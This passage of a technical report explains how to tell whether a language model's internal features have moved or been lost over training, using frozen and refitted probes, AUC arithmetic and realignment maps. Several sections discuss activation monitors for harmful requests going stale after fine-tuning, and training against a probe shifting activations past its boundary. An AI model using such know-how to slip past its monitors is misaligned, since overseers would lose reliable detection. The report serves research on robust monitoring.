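# Telling representational drift from representational collapse when tracking a model's features over training

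## What it means for a feature to move or to be lost

Representational drift is a change in how a neural network encodes a piece of information. Representational collapse, in the sense that matters most here, is the loss of the information itself. Both can happen during training, and they are easy to confuse because people usually notice either one through a drop in a detector's score. For example, a researcher builds a small detector that uses a language model's internal state to tell whether the text it is processing contains someone's home address. After the model is trained further, the detector does badly. The model may now encode this property in another form, which a new detector would find, or it may no longer encode it at all.

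Some developers use such detectors as safety checks, but they can fail when the model is updated. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) built detectors for four properties, including harmful requests and personal information, on two openly available language models. Duan then fine-tuned the models (trained them further on a narrower set of examples) and applied the old detectors unchanged. Depending on the fine-tuning method, between 43 and 54 percent of the detectors lost at least 0.05 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector is stale when its accuracy has fallen because the model changed. In a sample of 42 cases, Duan also trained new detectors on the updated models. These recovered a median of 98 percent of the lost performance, so most of the information the old detectors missed was still in the models.

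### Activations, features and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For a given input, each layer produces a vector of numbers, called the activation, at each token position. In models of the size Duan tested, this vector is a few thousand numbers long. What the model computes depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. Anyone who has two checkpoints can run the same sentence through both and compare the activations.

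A feature is a property of the input that the model encodes in its activations. Researchers usually assume that a feature lies along a direction, meaning that when the property is present, the activation shifts by roughly the same vector, whatever else is in the text. The concepts of drift and collapse don't depend on this assumption, but most of the tests for them would have to be redesigned without it.

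The detector in the story above is typically a linear probe. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results, and flags the input if the total exceeds a threshold. The researcher fits the weights to labeled examples. A frozen probe is fitted to an earlier checkpoint and applied unchanged to later ones. A refitted probe is a new linear probe trained on the later checkpoint's activations.

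Researchers often grade a probe by its AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that the probe scores a random example with the property higher than a random example without it. The AUC depends only on how the probe ranks examples, so the choice of threshold doesn't affect it.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Activations scatter around (0,0) when the feature is absent and around (2,0) when it is present. The scatter is normal noise with standard deviation 1 on each axis, and it stands in for everything else the activation encodes. The best probe outputs the first number.

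The probe's AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Positive scores have mean 2, negative scores have mean 0, and both have standard deviation 1, so the difference between a positive and a negative score has mean 2 and standard deviation √2. The AUC is therefore Φ(2/√2), or 0.92, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In general, the AUC is Φ(d/√2), where d is the separation between the two groups along the probe's direction.

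If training turns the feature's vector by 90 degrees, from (2,0) to (0,2), the change is pure drift. The groups are no longer separated along the first axis, so the frozen probe's score falls to 0.50, but a refitted probe uses the second coordinate and scores 0.92, as the original did. If the vector instead stays on its axis but shrinks to (0.2,0), the change is almost pure collapse. The frozen probe's score falls to 0.56, and refitting cannot raise it because no other direction separates the groups better.

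Smaller changes are more troublesome for anyone who has only the frozen probe to go on:

| Change during training | Feature's vector | AUC of frozen probe | AUC of refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0) | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Turn of 60 degrees | (1, 1.73) | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Shrinkage by half | (1, 0) | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Turn of 90 degrees | (0, 2) | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Shrinkage to a tenth | (0.2, 0) | 0.56 | 0.56 |

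A frozen probe's AUC of 0.76 can't distinguish a feature that has turned by 60 degrees without weakening from one that has lost half its strength. But an AUC far below 0.5 is evidence that the feature survives, because the probe still separates the examples and only ranks them backwards. For example, if the vector reverses to (−2,0), the frozen probe scores 0.08.

The example also shows that collapse comes in degrees. An AUC of 0.56 is close to guessing, but averaging 100 independent activations that share a label would shrink the noise to a tenth and return the AUC to 0.92. So "the information is gone" always means gone for a certain kind of reader with a certain amount of data. The AUC depends on the vector's length relative to the noise. If the noise grew tenfold and the vector stayed the same, the AUC would drop to the same 0.56, and if both shrank tenfold, nothing would be lost.

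*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports both patterns in real networks, as part of a project on networks that describe a model's activations in words. In one experiment, Dingeto trained the model to bring its activations closer to what a second network could rebuild from the verbal description. Existing probes lost accuracy on facts they could previously read, and so did freshly trained probes. The model's ability to predict text did not change, so measuring it would not have revealed the collapse. In another experiment, Dingeto simply continued a model's training. Frozen probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps, but mapping the new activations to the old ones with a simple function restored the probes' performance in all nine cases.

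### The ways a feature can move

The table shows rotation. Rotation weakens an old probe more in a real model than in the example, because random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal. Two random directions in 2,500 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a feature that rotates to an unrelated direction leaves its old probe with about one fiftieth of the original separation.

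A feature can also change scale. If the whole activation grows or shrinks by the same factor, the rankings and the AUC don't change. But the more the feature shrinks relative to the rest of the activation, the closer it comes to collapse.

A shift of the mean is another kind of change, and it is easy to miss in published results because it may not affect the AUC. In the original example, a probe with its alarm threshold at 1, halfway between the groups, catches 84 percent of positive examples. Subtracting 3 from the first number of every activation, whether or not the feature is present, leaves the groups as far apart as before and the AUC at 0.92, but at the same threshold the probe now catches only about 2 percent of positives. Something similar happened to a frozen probe for harmful text in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), where fine-tuning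 moved the activations across the probe's fixed boundary while harmful and benign examples remained separable.

The feature may also move from one set of neurons to another, where a neuron is a unit that supplies one number of the activation. Geometrically, this is a kind of rotation. Someone watching individual neurons would see some stop responding to the property while others start.

Finally, the model may come to encode the feature at another layer or token position, which is an awkward case for the definitions. Duan's probes, for example, take their input from the last token of the prompt at six chosen layers. If a model began to register personal information only at the token where it occurs, both the original probe and a refitted one would fail at the last token. A researcher who looked nowhere else would report a loss, even though the model still encoded the feature. A claim that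 a feature has collapsed therefore applies only to the layers and token positions that were tested.

These movements occur together. When Dingeto broke down the function that repaired the frozen probes, rotation accounted for about half of the recovery. The rest required stretching or shearing along about 16 to 64 directions.

### Drift in the brain

The term "representational drift" comes from neuroscience. In *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017) trained mice to run through a virtual T-shaped maze, where the color of the first walls determined whether turning left or right earned a reward. For about a month they recorded the same neurons in the posterior parietal cortex. The mice needed this region for the task, since suppressing its activity reduced their performance from about 85 percent correct to just above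 chance. Their behavior stayed mostly stable over the weeks, but the activity of these neurons changed a great deal. On a given day, some 29 percent of active neurons carried information about the type of trial, but only about 2 percent did so on every day the researchers could identify them.

Driscoll and colleagues also in effect compared frozen and refitted probes. A decoder (neuroscientists' term for a probe) retrained each day performed about equally well throughout. A decoder trained on a single day got worse as the time since that day grew. It stayed above chance because most of the neurons that changed gained or lost their response, and fewer than 5 percent switched to the opposite preference.

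*Causes and consequences of representational drift* (Rule, O'Leary and Harvey, 2019) uses "drift" to mean ongoing changes in neural representations without obvious changes in behavior. In the paper's example, two groups of neurons have activity y₁ and y₂, and the rest of the brain responds only to the sum y₁ + y₂, so y₁ can rise and y₂ can fall by the same amount without any effect downstream. The directions of such changes make up the "null space", and when a population has many more dimensions than the task requires, most random movement falls within it.

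In *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020) used linear decoders to estimate each mouse's position, speed and heading from the maze recordings. On a single day, the average error in position was about 47 centimeters, compared with about 1.5 meters for guessing. Decoders from one day again did worse on others. A decoder fitted to many days at once did better than random drift would allow, but worse than decoders fitted to individual days. Some of the drift evidently ran along directions that carry information about the task, and over time that part would degrade any fixed readout.

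In these experiments, stable behavior is a large part of the evidence that the information survived, since the mouse still makes the correct turn. In *Learning continually with representational drift*, van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues (2025) therefore define drift, in artificial networks as well as brains, as a change in the representation of a task without a change in performance on that task. Drift accumulates and does not revert, which distinguishes it from passing noise. If performance also changes, they call it learning or forgetting. This definition fits fine-tuning badly, because people fine-tune a model to change what it does. From here on, this report uses Duan and Dingeto's broader sense, in which a feature has drifted if the model still encodes it, but by different directions, neurons or offsets than before.

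Neuroscientists still disagree about what "representation" and "drift" mean, and many first dismissed drift as a measurement error, such as an electrode slipping toward a different cell, according to The Transmitter's *What 'drifting representations' reveal about the brain*. Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026), in *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, tracked the eyes of fourteen adults who saw some of the same images repeatedly over two to four weeks, and found that their gaze patterns grew less alike as more time passed between sessions. If the eyes take in different parts of a picture, some of the change in the neurons may come from the input rather than the code. People who study artificial networks can avoid this problem by feeding exactly the same tokens to every checkpoint.

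Researchers applied the term "representational drift" to artificial networks well before the recent work on probes. *The geometry of representational drift in natural and artificial neural networks* compared drift in the visual cortex of mice with the effect of dropout, a training method that silences random units, and found strong resemblances. *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, by Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak, found in simulations that networks can keep moving among solutions after they have learned a task.

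Measuring how much a representation has changed doesn't show how much of it has survived. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) reports correlations between the activity patterns of recurrent networks at different checkpoints. When the networks learned tasks one after another without protection, patterns from distant checkpoints were nearly uncorrelated, which the paper interprets as catastrophic overwriting of the earlier task. With replay, which mixes old examples into new training, the patterns stayed more alike. Overwriting is a plausible reading, but the correlations alone can't establish it. If a feature's vector moves from (2,0) to (0,2), the old and new vectors are also at right angles, but a refitted probe reads the new one as easily as the old.

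### What "collapse" refers to

"Collapse" is more ambiguous than "drift". In the sense used at the start of this section, a particular feature collapses, or is lost, when information about it can no longer be recovered from the activations.

People who fine-tune language models often use "representational collapse" more broadly. In the usage that Aghajanyan and colleagues popularized in 2020, it means that fine-tuning has made a pretrained model's representations less useful for other tasks. The model may have lost many features or only weakened them, and a drop in performance on other tasks is not enough to tell which.

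Elsewhere the word refers to whole-space collapse, in which the activations come to vary along only a few directions. A common measure is the participation ratio, which is the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances along each principal direction. If ten directions carry equal variance and the others carry none, the ratio is 10; if one direction carries nearly all the variance, it is close to 1. Whole-space collapse is easy to mistake for the loss of a given feature, but either can happen without the other. If all activations in the two-dimensional example flattened onto the first axis, a feature on that axis would remain perfectly readable, while one on the second axis would vanish. A model with thousands of dimensions can also lose one feature with hardly any effect on the ratio. *Common-Mode Collapse and Recovery in Direct Feedback Alignment* (2026), which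 concerns an alternative to the standard way of training networks, measures the two separately. It locates the checkpoint where the participation ratio is lowest, then fits decoders there to test what can still be read from the flattened activations.

Neural collapse is a kind of order that appears in classifiers after long training, and a network can undergo it without losing the feature it was trained on. Three quantities track it. NC1 falls as examples of the same class gather around a single point, NC2 falls as the class averages become evenly spaced, and NC3 falls as the classifier's final weights line up with those averages. In *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026), five networks that learned to recognize handwritten digits all crossed the paper's threshold for NC1 between epochs 335 and 360, an epoch being one pass through the training data. At that point, the digit's identity is about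 as easy to read from the activations as it could be. If any information is lost, it will be about differences within a class, such as the slant of a particular 7.

### Four criteria for survival

Watching a frozen probe isn't enough to tell whether a particular feature has survived. Researchers commonly use four criteria, and many apply more than one. Duan and Dingeto, for instance, both train new probes and try to map new activations back to their old positions.

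The most direct criterion for whether a feature survives is whether a new probe can read it. In the example, a refitted probe scores 0.92 after the quarter turn and 0.56 after the shrinkage, so the criterion correctly classifies the first as a move and the second as a loss. By this criterion, a feature is proven lost if refitted probes stay near chance even with plenty of labeled examples.

A researcher can instead test whether a simple function returns the feature to its old position. To do this, they fit a realignment map, usually linear plus an offset, to turn new activations into the old ones for the same inputs. This requires no labels. In the example, a quarter turn backwards brings (0,2) to (2,0), and the frozen probe works again. For the shrunken feature, the map could multiply the first number by ten, but it would also multiply the noise by ten, so the AUC would stay at 0.56. By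 this test, a feature is lost if no map of the permitted kind makes the frozen probe work again.

A third approach uses a learned dictionary of features instead of a probe for the property. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large dictionary of this kind and represents each activation with a few active entries from it. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on several checkpoints or models at once, with one shared set of feature activations, so researchers can follow an entry from one checkpoint to the next. A feature counts as surviving if its entry has a counterpart at the later checkpoint, and as lost otherwise.

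The last criterion is whether the model still uses the feature. Researchers usually test this by ablation, which means removing a direction or a set of neurons and measuring how the model's output changes. If removing whatever carries the feature doesn't change the output, the feature is lost by this criterion, even if a probe can still read it well. The criteria can disagree about the same checkpoint. Suppose the feature in the example turns from the first axis to the second, but the model's later layers still read only the first. A refitted probe scores 0.92 and a quarter turn restores the frozen probe's score, but the model doesn't use the feature.

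## Testing survival with a newly trained probe

The most direct of the four criteria counts a feature as surviving if a new linear probe can read it from the later checkpoint's activations. The best argument for this test is that its result depends on what the activations contain, not on whether they still suit an old probe. Davari and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, give the example of a network whose training shuffles the order of the numbers in its activations. Every number is still there, but the old classifier fails because its weights now multiply the wrong ones, while a new classifier can learn the new order.

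A feature can also exist in more than one copy. In the smallest example, from *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026), a model's activation has two numbers, the model writes a yes-or-no label y into both, and a probe happens to use the first. If the first number goes to zero, that probe becomes useless, but a new probe can read the label from the second with no loss of accuracy. Jiang found much the same in small trained networks. When Jiang deleted the direction a probe relied on, a refitted probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs.

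The test's results vary with the circumstances, as they should. Dingeto's refitted probes failed where the model had lost the information. According to *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, however, a fresh probe would separate the classes again after fine-tuning against a frozen one. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), refitting after routine updates changed the AUC by a median of at most 0.01.

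### How to run the test

The researcher runs the same labeled examples through every checkpoint. At each one, they train a new probe of the same kind, with the same number of training examples and the same penalty on large weights. They score the new probe and the frozen probe on the same held-out examples.

The held-out examples have to differ substantively from the training examples. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) uses matched types of prompts, such as questions about killing a Python process and questions about killing a person. Tsatsos kept each type in the same group as its counterpart and held out whole groups. If the groups had been split between the training and held-out sets, a probe could have scored well by recognizing phrases from its training set.

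Too few training examples bias the test toward finding a loss, because a weaker feature needs more data to find. Suppose the activations in the two-dimensional example had 2,000 dimensions instead, all with the same noise, and the probe's direction was the average positive activation minus the average negative one. With 1,000 examples of each kind, small errors in those averages would add up across the dimensions. The AUC would be about 0.84 instead of 0.92 for a feature with a separation of 2, and 0.62 instead of 0.76 for a feature with a separation of 1. The researcher would measure a fall of 0.22 when the true one is 0.16. To check for this, the researcher can double the training set and see whether the refitted probe's score rises.

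Before declaring a loss, the researcher also has to refit the probe at other layers and token positions, because the choice of layer can change the result considerably. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) reports that, in one language model followed through its original training, the gap in probe accuracy between the best layer and the final layer widened steadily to 0.317. Someone who probed only the final layer would have seen a much weaker feature.

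The best layer in a sweep looks good partly by luck, so the layer should be chosen on different data from the data used for the final score. Ravulapalli and Chadha excluded one of their older plots because it broke this rule. Tsatsos chose the layer using only the training groups, and for one model the choice ranged from layer 27 to layer 45 depending on which group was held out. Jiang points out that when a probe is nearly perfect at several layers, those layers are effectively tied for best. A change in the best layer between checkpoints is therefore weak evidence that the feature moved to the new layer, though failure at every layer is good evidence that the feature was lost.

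### Splitting the fall

With three scores in hand, the researcher can divide the frozen probe's fall into two parts:

original − frozen = (original − refitted) + (refitted − frozen)

The first bracket is the part a new probe can't recover, which counts as loss. The second is the part it recovers, which counts as movement. With enough data, the second bracket shouldn't be negative, since the frozen probe is itself a linear probe that refitting could have produced. If it is negative, the new probe probably had too few examples.

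Suppose training halves the vector in the background example and turns it by 60 degrees, from (2, 0) to (0.5, 0.87). The frozen probe uses only the first number, where the groups are now 0.5 apart, so its AUC is 0.64. A refitted probe uses the vector's full length, which is now 1, and scores 0.76. The original AUC was 0.92, so the frozen probe's score fell by 0.28. About 0.16 of that is loss, from the shorter vector, and 0.12 is movement, from the turn.

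These shares are less precise than they look because they depend on which change is counted first. The refit in effect counts the shrinkage first and attributes the rest of the drop to the turn. If the turn is counted first, it lowers the frozen probe's AUC from 0.92 to 0.76, and the shrinkage then lowers it to 0.64, so movement accounts for 0.16 of the drop and loss for 0.12. The order matters because AUC isn't proportional to the separation between the groups. Each change halves that separation, the shrinkage by halving the vector and the turn by rotating it 60 degrees, an angle whose cosine is 0.5. A researcher who wants shares that don't depend on the order can convert each AUC back to a separation and report the two ratios.

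The cosine rule also shows why a large rotation may do little harm to a probe. Tsatsos took probes for harmful requests from four base models and applied them unchanged to eight successors, four of them chat models and four trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUC on the main set of prompts changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. In the reasoning models, the old probes should have kept 82 to 86 percent of the separation if rotation were the only change, but they kept 88 to 98 percent. One reason may be that Tsatsos measured the rotation of the difference between the safe and unsafe averages, and a fitted probe doesn't point exactly along that difference.

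A refitted probe's score can stay steady however much the representation moves, because the probe adapts at every checkpoint. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026), in *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, argue that a probe's score always reflects both the probe and the activations. They tracked three kinds of image network using fixed random directions, and measured how much these revealed about which inputs would be hard for the finished network. Over training, the amount of information rose in two of the tasks and barely changed in the third, and it didn't always follow the scores of refitted probes. Someone studying drift therefore needs a frozen probe as well as a refitted one.

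### Forgetting in image models

Continual learning researchers, who train a network on one task after another, used the refit test before interest in language-model monitors drew attention to it. Networks trained this way usually do much worse on earlier tasks, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Davari and colleagues suspected that much of this drop came from representations moving rather than being lost. In their experiments, each task has its own final classifier on top of a shared network, so the old task's classifier serves as the frozen probe. They defined representation forgetting as the drop in old-task accuracy from the best linear classifier fitted before training on the new task to the best one fitted afterward.

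In one experiment they divided CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, into two tasks. Training on the second task took the network's accuracy on the first from 85 to 63 percent, but a refitted classifier lost only 5.7 points. By the split above, about 6 of the 22 points were loss and 16 were movement. They also refitted a probe at each of the network's six blocks of layers:

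| Block | Probe accuracy before second task | Probe accuracy after | Similarity of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.5% | 64.6% | 0.97 |
| 2 | 68.2% | 69.5% | 0.93 |
| 3 | 71.6% | 71.3% | 0.88 |
| 4 | 77.6% | 76.5% | 0.78 |
| 5 | 80.1% | 79.0% | 0.31 |
| 6 | 85.8% | 80.1% | 0.22 |

The similarities, which Davari and colleagues took from earlier work, come from a measure that ignores rotation and overall scale. A value of 0.31 at the fifth block therefore means the activations changed in ways that no rotation would undo, yet the probe there lost only about one point. The sixth block did lose information, and ended up no more informative than the fifth had been at the start.

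Longer task sequences cause larger losses. The researchers trained a network on ten tasks in a row from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The accuracy of the network's own classifier on the first task fell from 82.2 to 20.8 percent, while a refitted probe reached 64.8 percent. If a probe fitted at the start would have been about as accurate as the network's own classifier, then about 17 points of the drop came from lost information and 44 from features that had moved. Quadrupling the network's width raised the refitted probe's accuracy to 70.5 percent but hardly changed the final accuracy of the network's own classifier (21.2 percent), so only the refitted probe showed that wider networks retain more.

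Davari and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy on the old task may not capture everything a network knew about the old data, and that their tasks were fairly similar. *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning* (2025), which offers a theory of this kind of forgetting, nevertheless treats the drop in probe accuracy as the most relevant earlier measure. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) extends the work of Davari and colleagues but accepts a caution from van de Ven and colleagues that a successful probe doesn't straightforwardly show that the network kept its knowledge of the task.

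### A language model trained to write code

Ravulapalli and Chadha's study is the closest to the question of drift and collapse in a language model. They probe for bindings, which are links between two things that the model has to keep track of. Each prompt lists several entities, each with a one-word task, followed by some distracting text and a question about one entity's task. The pairs are redrawn for every prompt, so the task can't be inferred from the entity's name alone. The probe reads the activation at the last token of the question and picks the task from a pool of 25. Guessing from the whole pool would be right 4 percent of the time. The paper uses a stricter baseline, guessing only among the tasks in the prompt, which would be right 17 percent of the time with six pairs and 10 percent with ten.

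Ravulapalli and Chadha applied the probe to public checkpoints of Olmo 3, a seven-billion-parameter model, saved during reinforcement learning that rewarded it for code. The accuracy of a probe trained on the base model and then frozen fell from 0.864 to 0.714, a loss of 0.150. When the probe was refitted at each checkpoint, accuracy fell only to 0.792, a loss of 0.072. Both declines were fairly steady, and the refitted probe remained far above the baseline, so by this criterion the binding had at most weakened.

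Ravulapalli and Chadha say only that the fixed probe had become less compatible with the later checkpoints. With good reason, they explicitly decline to call the 0.072 information loss and the other 0.078 rotation.

The 0.078 includes everything that refitting the probe corrects, such as changes of scale and offset as well as rotation. Offsets matter here because accuracy is measured over many possible answers. If training adds a constant to one answer's score, the frozen probe will pick that answer too often, even if no direction has rotated. The 0.072 may include information that the model now encodes nonlinearly or at another token.

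A more basic problem is that a rotation can itself lower the refitted score. Suppose the noise in the background example had standard deviation 1 on the first axis and 2 on the second. If training turned the vector from (2, 0) to (0, 2), its length would stay the same, but it would now lie along the noisier axis, and the best new probe would score 0.76 instead of 0.92. Rotation alone would have made the feature harder to read, so rotation and information loss need not add up to the total change.

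The refitted probe's score falls by 0.072, but elsewhere the paper describes a probe on the same model as showing no trend over 2,400 steps of this training. These results are hard to reconcile unless the two measurements were set up differently. If each score came from 300 prompts, as in the other measurement, its standard error would be about 0.02. The released files lack the raw data for the paper's step-by-step results, so outsiders can't yet resolve the discrepancy.

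Training can also make a feature easier to read. When the developers of OLMo 2, an older model of the same family, fine-tuned the base model on examples of good answers, probe accuracy on bindings rose from 0.787 to 0.953. The model's own mistakes fell from 194 to 58 in 400 prompts over the same stage.

The model's answers can't replace the refit test, because a model can answer wrongly without having lost any information. Ravulapalli and Chadha show this with a label Z that is either 0 or 1 and a model that gives its two possible answers the scores 0 and Z − 2. The second score is always negative, so the model always chooses the first answer and is wrong half the time. But the second score is −2 for one label and −1 for the other, so the label can be read from it. In their experiments on Pythia, another open model, a decoder given only the scores for the candidate answers did about as well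 on the model's mistakes late in training as one given the final activation.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

A refitted probe is trained on labels, so with enough capacity it can learn a task that the model never represented. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed how to measure this risk. They trained probes to label the part of speech of words in context from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also built a control task in which each word in the vocabulary got a random label that it kept wherever it appeared, so a probe could do well only by memorizing words. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

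A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network was much better at memorizing, so its high score on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo's representations. This is the main reason to prefer linear probes for the refit test, though their 71.2 percent on the control shows that they memorize too.

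Training the same kind of probe at every checkpoint doesn't remove the problem, because memorizing may get easier or harder as the activations change. Hewitt and Liang saw such a difference between two layers of ELMo. The probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 against 96.6 percent) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). A likely explanation is that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and the probe relies on it. Similarly, if training makes words easier to identify between two checkpoints, a refitted probe could keep its score even as the feature fades. The control task therefore has to be run at both checkpoints.

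Researchers have since adapted the idea to other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help when patched into another run. Activations from early positions in the reasoning help more often, so a probe might learn only position. One control tests for this by shuffling the labels among activations at the same position. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels outperform this control by an average of 0.284 AUC on one model and 0.263 on another.

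*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that a random labeling tests only the probe, since a random label attached to a word is still a function of the word, and the activations encode words. In its experiments, a method that seemed highly selective by other tests scored 74.5 percent on a control task, which made it the least selective by that measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures the length of the shortest message that could convey the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that has to memorize the labels makes the message longer, even if it ends up just as accurate, and the researcher doesn't have to tune the probe's size first.

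A more direct remedy for the refit test is to measure how well a probe does on a model that never learned the feature. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) makes this comparison for image classifiers that are supposed to have forgotten one of ten classes. A new linear probe recognized that class 98.2 percent of the time in the original network and 45.1 percent of the time in a network retrained without the class, because features learned from other images carry over. A refitted score of 45 percent would therefore be consistent with complete loss, even though guessing gives only 10 percent. Retraining a large language model without a feature is impractical for most people, but they can at least probe an untrained copy. On ELMo's word-labeling task, a linear probe on a partly untrained network already scored 96.3 percent.

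It also helps to compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the text. If the classifier does as well, the probe may be detecting alarming words rather than harm. Any working language model will keep encoding those words, so in that case the refitted probe's score would stay high even if the model no longer represented harm. Tsatsos's probes beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUC on the prompts with matched wording, and by 0.03 to 0.20 on a second set of prompts.

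### Encodings that a linear probe misses

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a feature has been lost when the probe is too simple to detect it. Suppose the activations scatter around (2, 2) or (−2, −2) when a feature is present, and around (2, −2) or (−2, 2) when it is absent. A linear probe trained in the usual way, such as by logistic regression, will do about as well as guessing, because the two groups have the same average. But checking whether the two numbers have the same sign is right about 96 percent of the time.

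Hewitt and Liang found a milder case when they trained probes to predict which word each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. The best simple probe reached 91.0 percent and a small neural network reached 92.8, even after both were tuned for selectivity. Some information about sentence structure was evidently available only to the nonlinear probe. It therefore makes sense to refit both kinds of probe at both checkpoints, with control tasks for each. If the linear score falls and the nonlinear one holds, the information is still there in another form. Whether that counts as survival depends on how the feature will be used, because a monitor that can run only a linear probe can no longer detect it reliably.

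### Changed inputs and changed labels

The refit test assumes that only the model has changed. This holds when every checkpoint processes the same fixed texts, but it may not when the probe is applied to the model's own answers, as in many monitors. A fine-tuned model may write shorter or blander answers, and a refitted probe's score could then fall because the answers contain less to detect. Running both checkpoints on one saved set of answers avoids this problem, although the later model then processes text that it wouldn't have written.

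Labels can change as well. If the label is "the model is about to answer wrongly", each checkpoint has its own set of positive examples. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's Pythia experiments, the model got 330 out of 400 prompts wrong at an early checkpoint and 272 at the last one. If a probe does better on the later mistakes, the feature may have become more readable, or the prompts may just be easier. Scoring both checkpoints on the prompts that both got wrong would help, but it would leave a smaller sample.

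### How much two estimates differ by chance

Some of the difference between any two scores is due to chance. With 200 positive and 200 negative examples, an AUC of 0.76 has a standard error of about 0.024, so a drop of 0.02 or 0.03 is hard to distinguish from no change. Comparisons between probe directions are easier to misread. Two probes fitted to different samples from the same checkpoint will point in slightly different directions, so the angle between the old probe and the refitted one, which researchers often report as a measure of drift, can be above zero even when there is no drift.

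The remedy is a split-half baseline. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) uses one to check rotation between layers of a finished model, rather than during training. Henry estimated directions for 17 concepts in 29 models. Between the start and end of the stretch of layers in which a concept takes shape, the cosine between its directions averaged 0.285, an angle of about 73 degrees. To measure the noise, Henry split the examples in half, estimated the direction from each half at the same layer, and compared the two. The cosine averaged 0.970 (about 14 degrees) in seven models, so most of the rotation was real. In an eighth, it averaged 0.760 (about 41 degrees), so a rotation of that size in that model would not be evidence of a real change.

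Henry notes one weakness in this comparison, which is that the baseline comes from the layer where the concept is clearest, while the rotation is measured from an earlier layer where the estimates are noisier. The same problem can arise across checkpoints when a feature weakens, because its later direction is harder to estimate and will seem to have turned more than it did. The baseline should therefore come from both checkpoints, with more attention to the noisier one.

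*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) derives a formula for what to expect. If the probe's direction is the difference between the two groups' averages, and the noise is the same in every dimension, then the cosine between the estimates from two halves is about

1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ²/d.

Here n is the number of examples in each group, ρ is the separation in units of the noise, and d is the number of dimensions. With a separation of 2, 250 examples per group and 2,000 dimensions, κ is 0.5 and the expected cosine is only 0.11, even though the feature hasn't moved. With 10,000 examples per group, it is 0.83. Henry's much higher figure, from about 250 pairs, suggests that real concepts are often easier to estimate than this, but it also shows why the baseline has to be measured for each model. Without that baseline, even a very high cosine is difficult to interpret. The paper examines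 a published value of 0.996 and finds that, under one of two sets of assumptions, it was no higher than the baseline with 512 or more examples.

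## Testing survival by mapping new activations back onto old ones

A refitted probe learns from labels, so its score can reflect what the probe has learned as well as what the model encodes. In the realignment test, the researcher instead uses unlabeled texts to fit one simple map from the new activations to the old ones, and uses labels only to score the frozen probe on the mapped activations. If the frozen probe works again, the feature has moved rather than disappeared.

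The best argument for this test is that one map has to repair every probe at a layer. Duan, for example, fitted one map for each combination of model, update and layer, without using labels for harmful requests or personal information, and then applied the same map to the detectors of both. If both detectors recover, the most likely explanation is that the representation moved as a whole and both features moved with it.

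The method comes from work on translation, where researchers used a small dictionary of word pairs to fit a linear map from one language's word vectors to another's. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), which recounts this history, says the rotation-only version of the method requires equal numbers of dimensions, a linear relationship, and matched pairs. Activations from two checkpoints of one model have the same number of dimensions, and running any text through both gives a matched pair, so only the linear relationship is in doubt.

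### Fitting the map

Let X be a table of new activations, with one row for each input and one column for each dimension, and let Y hold the old activations for the same inputs. The researcher first subtracts the average activation from each table, μ_new from X and μ_old from Y. The least-squares map is the matrix A that minimizes the total squared error

‖XA − Y‖²

and its solution is

A = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY

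where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. If XᵀX has no inverse, A = X⁺Y gives a solution, where X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X, as Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, set out. With the averages put back, the full map sends a new activation x to (x − μ_new)A + μ_old. Maps of this form, linear plus an offset, are called affine. They can rotate, stretch, shear and shift.

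The orthogonal Procrustes map is stricter. Apart from the shift, it can only rotate or reflect, so it preserves every distance and angle. It minimizes the same error under the condition that QᵀQ is the identity matrix. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) derives the solution by expanding the error:

‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(YᵀXQ)

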